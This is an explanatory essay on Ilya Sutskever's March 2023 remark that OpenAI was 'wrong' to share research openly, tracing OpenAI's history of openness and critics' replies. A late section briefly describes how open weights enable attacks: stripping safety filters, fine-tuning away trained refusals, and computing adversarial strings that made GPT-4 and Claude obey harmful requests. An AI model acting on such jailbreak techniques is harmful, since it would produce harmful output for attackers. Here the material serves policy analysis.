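# Ilya Sutskever's "We were wrong" about OpenAI's early openness (March 2023)

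## What did Sutskever say in March 2023, and what reasons did he give?

Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and was then its chief scientist, said in March 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research openly. OpenAI had announced the language model GPT-4 on 14 March without explaining how it had built the model. James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge, asked Sutskever about this and published his answers the next day in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* (2023). "We were wrong," Sutskever told him. "Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing very powerful AI "is a bad idea" and that everyone would find this obvious within a few years.

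Sutskever studied in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton and worked on AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people credit with starting the deep learning boom. He later worked at Google and then became one of the architects of OpenAI's GPT models, according to the introduction to Stanford eCorner's talk *Inside OpenAI* (2023; transcript dated 26 April). He has since left OpenAI and is now identified as a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*).

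OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised openness. By 2023 it was a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, and in January it had struck a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported. Its new model, GPT-4, accepted text and images and produced text. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the consumer version of ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom 10%.

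### What a developer can publish and what it can release

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Training adjusts numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model without asking its developer.

A developer makes two separate decisions that people arguing about "openness" often treat as one. The first is research disclosure, or whether to publish the model's architecture, size, data, computing power and training method. The second is whether to let people download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. By open-sourcing, Sutskever means releasing a model for anyone to run and change. Stricter definitions of open source also require the code and information about the training data.

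A developer that keeps a model's weights can still sell the use of the model. OpenAI offered GPT-4 to businesses through an API, a programming interface that sends customers' text to the company's servers and returns the model's output. This lets the company monitor what people do and cut them off, whereas it could not monitor a model running on someone else's computer. Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reports that Sutskever defended the launch by pointing to terms of use that forbade certain malicious uses and to monitoring procedures for catching violations.

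Releasing a model's weights and publishing how it was made are separate decisions. OpenAI let anyone download the weights of GPT-2 and published its layer count, but it documented the sources and filtering of the training text poorly, as *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) points out. A company could also publish every detail of its method and withhold the weights. OpenAI withheld both the weights and the details of its method for GPT-4.

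### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes one short paragraph to how the company made the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual network design for language. OpenAI trained it on publicly available data and data licensed from other companies, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers to steer its later behaviour. OpenAI declined to give further details about architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models.

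OpenAI gave no other justification. It did not rank the two reasons or explain how disclosing a fact such as the number of parameters might endanger anyone.

OpenAI withheld the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 even when presenting one of the main results in its technical report. It had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. The charts that show this set GPT-4's computing power to 1 on the horizontal axis, so readers cannot work out the real figure. OpenAI did say that it planned to give more technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It also open-sourced Evals, its software for testing models, which let outsiders measure GPT-4's performance without knowing how it was built.

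### The interview

Sutskever told Vincent that both grounds were "self evident", and then took them in turn.

Sutskever cited competition as a reason for the secrecy. GPT-4 "is not easy to develop", he said, adding that it had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. "You can see this as a maturation of the field," he said, describing a change from publishing findings to guarding products. He gave other reporters the same reason that week. An hour after the announcement, he declined to discuss the model's size with MIT Technology Review, whose article *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023) quotes him as saying "it's pretty competitive out there". He told Kahn that competition was the primary reason for the secrecy and that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly.

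Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding information about GPT-4, but he expected that to change. He said the models were already potent and becoming more so, and that at some point it would be "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with them. As capabilities rose, he said, it made sense not to "disclose them", though it is hard to tell from the printed answer whether "them" means the models, the capabilities or the methods. He was clearer with Kahn, saying that once models had capabilities that "could be easily very harmful", safety would require limits on information about how their makers had created them. So he did think the safety argument would eventually cover research disclosure as well as weights.

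Vincent then raised some observers' suspicion that OpenAI was hiding its training data for fear of lawsuits, since developers scrape much of such data from the web and a good part of it is probably under copyright. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters. This was his competition argument again, applied to data, and it doesn't exclude a legal motive. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply. His silence doesn't show that the data included such material, but it doesn't rule it out either.

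He was more forthcoming about the cost of closing models. He agreed that there was "merit" in the idea that open-sourcing helps people to develop safeguards: "If more people would study those models, we would learn more about them". OpenAI's remedy was to give certain academic and research institutions access to its systems. How far that access went became plainer in the Stanford talk, where the interviewer, Ravi Belani, passed on what researchers were asking for: use of the models without safeguards, details of how OpenAI had trained them, and the weights. Sutskever recommended "intermediate approaches". Researchers could query the models, he said, and the models' behaviour was complicated enough to be extremely interesting to study by itself. He offered neither the training details nor the weights. (Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI, one of several critics in Vincent's article, thought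 the training data was the very thing people needed to see.)

### The question Vincent asked and the one Sutskever answered

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing its research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong." He said that if one believes, as OpenAI did, that AI will at some point be "extremely, unbelievably potent", then "it just does not make sense to open-source". He specified that he meant AGI, artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

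This does not answer Vincent's question, because he asked about disclosing research and Sutskever talked about releasing models. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights, anyone with the hardware could have run it, but publishing the parameter count would not have made that possible. Someone could agree that an AGI's weights should stay private and still think OpenAI should say what it trained its models on.

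Published methods help other people build the same model, and some of them may then release or misuse it. Sutskever came close to this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that month, when he said that companies were publishing less and that a promising research direction would therefore take longer to be rediscovered. But he was describing how rivals converge on the same ideas, and he did not present the delay as a safety measure. The argument is also weaker than it looks, because a published method mostly helps the few organisations that can afford to follow it, whereas published weights help everybody else as well. In the Stanford talk, Sutskever said that the cost of large training runs had already left universities unable to compete.

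Sutskever's use of the past tense in "We were wrong" is also odd, because the reason he gave was about the future and he named no earlier release that had done any harm.

Sutskever also said he fully expected that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Vincent prints the sentence twice, once after the answer about safety and once, following an ellipsis, after the admission, so its place in the conversation is uncertain. The wording is very broad. Sutskever referred to "AI" without saying how capable it has to be, and he was predicting what everyone would come to think.

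### The capability threshold

Six weeks later Sutskever added the missing qualification. Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip from the same talk, has the fullest statement of his view from that spring, and it begins with the case for openness. He said the reason to open-source AI is to prevent concentration of power among the people who build it. A person might well call it undesirable, he said, for a small number of companies to control a very powerful technology.

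He weighed this against near-term commercial incentives, which he thought too obvious to dwell on, and a longer-term argument. In his example, someone tells an AI to create a biological research laboratory by itself, and it does the paperwork, rents the space, hires the technicians and pulls together the experiments. "Should this be open sourced also?" he asked. He did not say that the laboratory would make anything dangerous. The example seems to matter because it shows how much one person could do alone, when today such a project needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might ask what it is for.

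Sutskever said that open-sourcing is "a great thing" when capability is low, but that at some point capability "will become so vast that it will be obviously irresponsible to open source models". He acknowledged that people could debate where that point lies, and he proposed no test for finding it.

Put together from the Verge interview and the Stanford talk, the argument runs roughly like this:

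1. AI models are potent and are becoming more so.
2. At some level of capability, a person who wants to do great harm with a model will find it easy.
3. Open-sourcing a model puts it in the hands of everyone, including such people, and the developer can no longer monitor them or cut them off.
4. At that level, the harm outweighs what openness is good for, namely outside study and the dispersal of power.
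5. Therefore, past that level, developers should not open-source their models.

Only premise 1 describes the world of March 2023. Premises 2 and 4 are predictions. Premise 3 holds at any date, and Sutskever didn't state it, presumably because it seemed obvious.

Premise 4 has the least support. Sutskever said that the dangers of AI "come into conflict with each other", and that conflict remains as models improve. Greater capability makes it more dangerous to give strangers access to a model, but also more dangerous for a handful of companies to hold it alone. He did not explain why the danger of misuse should grow faster.

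The argument also depends on OpenAI preventing its unpublished model weights from being leaked or stolen. Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online weeks before GPT-4 appeared. When Patel asked about spies, Sutskever said that one "absolutely can't discount that", but that he trusted OpenAI's security staff and was not worried about a leak.

Sutskever also favored caution in releasing models that were not open. When Patel asked how sure a developer should be before releasing any model, he answered, "The more capable the model, the more confident we need to be." On the day GPT-4 launched, he had told MIT Technology Review that he would like companies to find some process that allows slower releases of models with unprecedented capabilities. His threshold for open-sourcing looks like a stricter case of this general view, because a developer cannot take back downloaded weights.

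The argument does not justify the secrecy around GPT-4, and Sutskever did not claim that it did. Belani asked him whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or for money, perhaps because of a "devil's compact" with Microsoft. Sutskever answered that the current level of capability was "still not that high", and not high enough for safety to be the reason. "Right now, it is indeed in the competitive phase," he said, adding that safety would become the obvious reason later.

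This makes "flat out, we were wrong" harder to interpret. If open-sourcing weak models is a great thing, and even GPT-4 was not yet strong enough for safety to decide the matter, then the much weaker models that OpenAI had released before it were weak enough to open-source. The most charitable reading is that he meant a laboratory that expects to build AGI should not have committed itself to openness as a general rule, however harmless its early releases were.

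## How open had OpenAI been, and had it meant to stay open?

OpenAI never committed to openness without exceptions. In December 2015 its founders made two loosely worded public commitments, one about releasing technology and one about publishing research.

In its certificate of incorporation of 8 December, OpenAI committed to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It therefore promised only to try, and only when open-sourcing was "applicable", a condition the certificate does not define. A copy of the certificate accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) at California's registry of charities.

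Three days later Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, published the founding announcement, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted in full. They wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Encouraging publication still left OpenAI free to withhold work. The announcement also included a safety limit, since the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

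In private they had talked about exceptions from the start. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message of June 2015 in which Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, proposed the laboratory to the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Altman suggested an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. In November Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. (The bylaws that OpenAI later filed in California have no article on this, to judge by their table of contents.)

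Musk's public reason for openness, quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, was that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group has an "AI superpower". Hiring was another reason, according to the emails. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote of the founding announcement. OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay, but it could offer freedom to publish. It first offered its founding team $175,000 each, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory.

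### The emails of 2 January 2016

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk. The whole exchange is in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints court documents. Hassabis had seen Musk and others "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews. He warned that open sourcing was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world, and he linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Hassabis had a stake in the question because he ran the competitor that OpenAI's founders feared most, but Alexander had no obvious stake in it.

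Alexander worried about a race between careful AI builders and careless ones, who have an advantage because they don't spend years testing. The careful builders can win only if they start well ahead, and publishing everything eliminates that lead.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied within the hour and restated the argument in one sentence. He wrote that if a "hard takeoff" happens (a sudden jump from modest AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI), and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with access to an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI that takes off.

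He then concluded that as the field got closer to building AI, it would make sense "to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

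The email makes a different argument from the one Sutskever gave The Verge seven years later. In the interview, he talked about people who would use a powerful model to do harm. In the email, the danger comes from people who would build one carelessly and who already have the hardware but lack the science. The email therefore gives a safety reason for withholding research, which the interview mostly lacked, but that reason depends on a hard takeoff that Sutskever did not say he expected.

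The parenthesis is awkward for OpenAI because the reason Sutskever gave for being open for now was that it helped with hiring. He may also have believed that early systems were harmless and that outsiders would find their faults, but he didn't mention either reason.

### What OpenAI told the public

The public got part of this message early. In March 2016 a fact checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology".

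An early "About" page on the company's website went further. It lists a staff of 60, which probably dates it to 2017. The page promised that "We will not keep information private for private benefit", and the same sentence said that OpenAI expected in the long term "to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". The promise is the firmest of OpenAI's early statements about openness, because it has no qualifier such as "seek to" or "when applicable".

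OpenAI issued its charter in April 2018. The charter said that OpenAI published most of its AI research at the time, but expected "safety and security concerns" to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. Altman had sent a draft containing this passage to Musk, who had by then left the board, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

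Another change that year got less attention. American nonprofits describe their mission in their annual tax returns, and OpenAI's return for 2016 included the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison (2026) compared the returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that OpenAI dropped those words in 2018.

Competition had already come up in private. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its existing funding. He argued that if OpenAI kept doing research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Brockman told Musk the same day that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, though he also wanted it to keep other laboratories "honest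 and open" by example.

### Musk v. Altman

The 2016 exchange became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. On 5 March of that year, the company responded by publishing a selection of emails in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). It argued that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted Sutskever's message as proof. The quotation in the body of the post stops just before the words about recruitment. Sutskever is one of the post's listed authors.

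OpenAI cut the message at the same place in court. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) used the email and the certificate to show that the founders had always meant openness to have limits. (It also misquoted the certificate, turning "when applicable" into "where applicable", which changes little.)

Musk's lawyers, by contrast, alleged in the *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025) that Altman had sold Musk on a nonprofit that would "decentralize its technology by making it open source". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she thought it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. In January 2026 she let the trust claim go to trial. In her summary, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to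 Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit.

At trial Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked jurors to consider whether OpenAI had a charitable mission to develop safe AI "open-sourced for the good of humanity", The Ringer (2026) reported. William Savitt, for OpenAI, replied that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The documents show that Savitt was right about "everything", but they leave open whether OpenAI made a smaller promise. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the jurors did not rule on the merits, and no court has decided whether OpenAI owed the public any openness.

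Sutskever apparently didn't discuss open source when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Neither Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* nor ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) mentions him doing so. Both report his view that OpenAI's mission was larger than its structure, and the first adds that he denied promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

The trial also raised the question of when OpenAI removed the open-source clause from its certificate. KTVU's *Live updates*, in a rather garbled summary of the defence's closing argument, says this happened in 2022 because OpenAI did not want to speed up competitors. The year is doubtful. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing the restructuring, cites amended articles that OpenAI filed on 23 April 2020. These give the company's purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which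 differs from the purpose in the 2015 text. The letter does not discuss the open-source clause, but OpenAI probably removed it in that rewriting. If so, the certificate had lacked the clause for almost three years when GPT-4 was released.

### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the charter's warning in February 2019, when it announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI cited the charter, called the decision an experiment, and admitted it wasn't sure it was right.

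It did publish a paper describing the model and how it worked. It kept back the training code, the dataset and all but the smallest set of weights, and then released the rest in stages:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Others were already building their own versions of GPT-2. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made a version of the largest model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, and argued that the field needed practice in holding back releases. But on 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of 1.5 billion parameters that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

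So the delay gained about six months. Two students were able to copy the model from its published description, which is perhaps the best evidence for Sutskever's later view that safety would require limits on research disclosure, although this model was cheap to copy.

When OpenAI released the last weights, it reported findings on credibility, detection and misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07, so most of the gain came between those two smaller models. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on without other checks. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI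 had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

That last finding could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that misuse happened where OpenAI could not see it. Nine months with one model was too little evidence to tell these explanations apart.

Many researchers thought the decision was wrong from the first week. Hugh Zhang, writing in The Gradient, asked OpenAI to release the model and compared it with Photoshop, which did limited damage because everyone knew photographs could be faked. Others complained that journalists had seen the full model before most scientists could test it, and suspected a publicity stunt. Academics pointed out that withholding weights most hurts people without large computing budgets, while a state or a big company could train its own copy.

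### GPT-3 and the debate about publishing

In May 2020 OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size, architecture, mixture of training data and the computing power used to train it. In June it opened access to the model through its API, but it never released the weights.

In 2020 OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of open-sourcing. The first was that the income would help pay for its research. The second was that the model was so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used the weights anyway. The third was that an API let OpenAI respond to misuse, which is much the same safety argument Sutskever would make in 2023.

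OpenAI's circumstances had changed since GPT-2. In March 2019, a month after the first GPT-2 release, it set up its capped-profit company. It said it hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI, though it was open to "non-distracting" income such as licensing in the meantime. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI later told the court that GPT-3 needed over 17,000 times the computing power of the first GPT model.

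People outside OpenAI had also been working out when withholding research is justified. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished kinds of openness that others had treated as one. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good. Openness about source code and science looked beneficial in the short term, but he thought it could later make the race to advanced AI so close that any developer who delayed for safety would fall behind. Sutskever had made a similar argument in his 2016 email.

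People who defended publishing AI research often drew on computer security, where researchers disclose a flaw so that others can fix it. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that this reasoning does not automatically apply to AI. A software company can patch a program in days, but no similar fix protects the public from convincing fake text. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what attackers already know and whether a fix exists. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, recommended that researchers consider harmful uses early in a project and report them in their papers. It also recommended that conferences review those uses, but it did not ask the field to stop publishing.

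In all of this work, the reason for holding back is to prevent harm to the public, not to protect a company's lead.

### What changed with GPT-4

| Model | Method | Weights | OpenAI's reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Paper published; training code and dataset withheld | All released within nine months | Misuse |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Detailed paper published | Withheld; access by API | Income, cost of running the model, control of misuse |
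| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld; access by API | Competition and safety, with competition first |

OpenAI had thus stopped releasing the weights of its main language models almost three years before Sutskever's interview. In March 2023 it went further and did not disclose how it had made GPT-4.

"We were wrong" can be read as a change of principle, meaning that OpenAI's leaders stopped believing in sharing. The phrase itself and the disappearance of the open-source clause and the line about openly sharing plans suggest this. Alternatively, the founders may have expected the change from the beginning, and it came in March 2023. The 2016 email, Brockman's answer to Wired, the "About" page and the charter all fit this reading.

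The second reading has more evidence behind it, at least for Sutskever himself, but it makes "We were wrong" an odd thing for him to say. In 2016 he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being and wrote that it should end as AI came closer. If OpenAI then shared for a few years and stopped, the plan had worked and he had no mistake to admit. He may have meant the public image of OpenAI as a laboratory that gives everything away, which its founders had encouraged because it helped them hire.

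The plan also doesn't cover the main reason Sutskever gave in March 2023 for secrecy about GPT-4, which was to keep rivals from copying it. OpenAI could reply that income and a technical lead serve its mission, so secrecy for competitive reasons isn't for private benefit, but that would stretch the promise on the old "About" page a long way. Readers of that page and of the charter had grounds to expect less openness for the sake of safety, but not to protect a product from competitors.

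## How did critics answer, and do the arguments hold?

Most early reactions to the secrecy around GPT-4 were negative, as Vincent reported, and many started with the company's name. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, reported that Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, didn't mind OpenAI keeping its technical details private but thought it should then call itself "ClosedAI". The more substantial complaints were mostly about research disclosure. The critics wanted to know how OpenAI had made the model, and few asked to download it, whereas Sutskever's "We were wrong" was about releasing models.

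### Knowing where the model will fail

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected in a Twitter thread on the day of the launch, which he reposted a week later. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that training data shapes a model's output, including its biases, so people who know nothing about the data can't tell where they shouldn't use the model. He told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

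Schmidt also doubted OpenAI's judgement about data. For GPT-2, OpenAI had judged the quality of web pages by their upvotes on the discussion site Reddit, and for GPT-3 it used the resulting collection as a standard for filtering a much larger crawl of the web. Schmidt's company had just mapped a public recreation of the GPT-2 collection, and he said it was "crazy easy to find awful stuff" in it. He had no idea whether OpenAI had filtered such pages out of its own data.

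One reply to Schmidt is that anyone with access to GPT-4 could test it on the task they had in mind, and OpenAI had released its testing software. But testing only finds the failures that a tester thinks to look for. The scores can also mislead, because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that outsiders can't check for this without information about the data. So Schmidt's objection holds, but it supports publishing a description of the data, and releasing GPT-4's weights would not have answered it.

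### Checking and repairing it

William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted the business case for secrecy. He said in VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research* that OpenAI had every right to stop others from copying its models. But he objected that it had published a long, academic-looking paper full of benchmark results that nobody could validate. He feared this would set a "bad precedent" for startups whose founders did not come from academia, and he asked how researchers could suggest a fix when the model went wrong. He also said OpenAI had been thoughtful about preventing harm.

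Scientists made similar complaints. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, told Nature for *GPT-4 is here* (2023) that it was "completely impossible to do science" with a model like GPT-4. The psychologist Claudi Bockting told Nature that people find it very hard to be accountable for something they cannot oversee. In April, Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, proposed that researchers should not have to compare a new system with an existing model, or baseline, unless that model is open and reasonably reproducible. Willison quotes her proposal in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. The rule would not require OpenAI to do anything and would only stop scientists from treating a commercial product as a scientific standard.

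The worry about reproducibility had a precedent. Blankvoort (2026) reports in *The benefits of open-source AI* that nearly a hundred papers had relied on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and that many of those studies could not be reproduced because the model was closed.

How much access outsiders need depends on what they are studying. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that researchers who measure a model's behaviour can often manage with queries through an API. Work on making models follow human preferences usually requires fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), which an API can also offer. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, need nearly full access. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in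 ways that required the weights. Seger and colleagues suggest meeting some of these needs with special APIs for trusted researchers, but warn that a developer who grants the permissions can end up deciding which questions researchers ask.

Openness helps more people find faults, but Falcon's case is weaker when it comes to fixing them. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for every user at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fix for an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to install it.

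### Commerce and copyright

Some critics thought safety was an excuse. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes a tweet by Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech: "They are just protecting their place in the market." The Canadian writer Stephen Downes, commenting on Vincent's article, thought Sutskever's case made "business sense" rather than "safety sense".

This accusation mostly fails against Sutskever, because he had told reporters that competition was the bigger reason. It is stronger against OpenAI's technical report, which cited both competition and safety without ranking them. Some of the complaints also came from people with a stake in the matter. Emad Mostaque, who offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI, ran Stability AI, a direct competitor. Falcon remarked that many of those tweeting were rivals annoyed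 that they couldn't replicate the results.

Schmidt suspected a legal motive. Artists were suing Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on their work. The company had used a public dataset, so people could look up whether their images were in it, as Vice explains. Nobody could check GPT-4's training data this way. Even Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy*, one of the few articles to find OpenAI's safety reasons plausible, listed avoiding legal scrutiny as another reason for the secrecy.

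None of these writers had evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were thinking. Fear of lawsuits would explain why OpenAI withheld details of its dataset, but not why it also withheld the number of parameters and the hardware. Competition explains all three, so the copyright explanation is possible but unnecessary. Whatever the motive, the secrecy made it harder for writers and artists to find out whether OpenAI had used their work, and they could reasonably object to that.

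### Who should decide

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but she worried about the centralisation of power. "It shouldn't be up to individual companies" to make such decisions, she said, and she wanted codified practices, with independent third parties examining a model's risks and whether to release it. Her argument applies equally to a company that gives its model away. Seger and colleagues make the same point when they call the decision to open-source consequential in itself.

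The blogger Tim Boucher argued from Sutskever's own premise that if AI is going to be too powerful for ordinary people to control, it will also be too powerful for any one corporation. This is a good objection, since Sutskever never explained why the danger of misuse would outgrow the danger of concentrated power. But it doesn't follow that everyone should have a copy, and Boucher himself wanted humanity to own the technology collectively.

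Seger and colleagues think open weights disperse power only partly. Open-sourcing lets more people take part in developing AI, but it gives the public little say in how companies and governments control it. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, and a company that releases one can absorb other people's improvements and hire developers who already know its tools. Kapoor and colleagues see more value in open weights, because the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, while users of an open one can set their own rules. The two views are compatible, because a hospital that runs an open-weight model controls its own copy but has no influence over what the developer builds next.

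### From "extremely potent" to "do not open-source"

Sutskever's inference leaves out several steps. A very powerful technology might still be safe to share if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, or if defenders gained more from it than attackers. Later in 2023, Seger and colleagues, a group based around the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to supply the missing steps.

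They grant that open-sourcing most software and AI had so far done more good than harm, and that current models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they claim that some models likely to appear in the near future will be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to release once society has better defences, a possibility Sutskever did not mention.

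The argument depends on whether releasing a model's weights helps attackers more than defenders. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its safety filter, which in Stable Diffusion's case meant deleting one line of code. They can also fine-tune the model to restore abilities its developer had trained it not to use. Weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used two open models to compute strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same method worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The cost of training a model offers little protection once its weights are released, because running it costs far less. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on training its largest Llama 2 model, while answering a 750-word prompt with it cost 6 cents at most.

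They would pursue the benefits of openness by other means, such as staged release through an API, access for vetted auditors, and rewards for people who report safety failures. They acknowledge that a laboratory that picks its own auditor may pick a friendly one. They also note that OpenAI's reward scheme for ChatGPT drew over 1,500 submissions but revealed few problems that the company's own testers had missed.

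Kapoor and colleagues replied, in effect, by asking for studies that measure marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools. The group of 25 included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all release or support open models. They examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They considered these six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

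### A cyberattack, step by step

Their method has six steps. One of their own examples is an attacker who uses an open-weight model to find flaws in software automatically.

1. **Identify the threat.** A lone hacker, a small group or a state searches for flaws to exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
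3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders run the same tools and patch what they find, protect systems in layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In February 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. Closed models might not be much safer, because looking for flaws is often legitimate work and a company monitoring its API would struggle to tell who means harm.
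5. **Ask how easily defences can adapt.** Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders must keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence must not change dramatically as models improve.

The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, many of the models could run on a laptop or phone, and good defences were hard to find.

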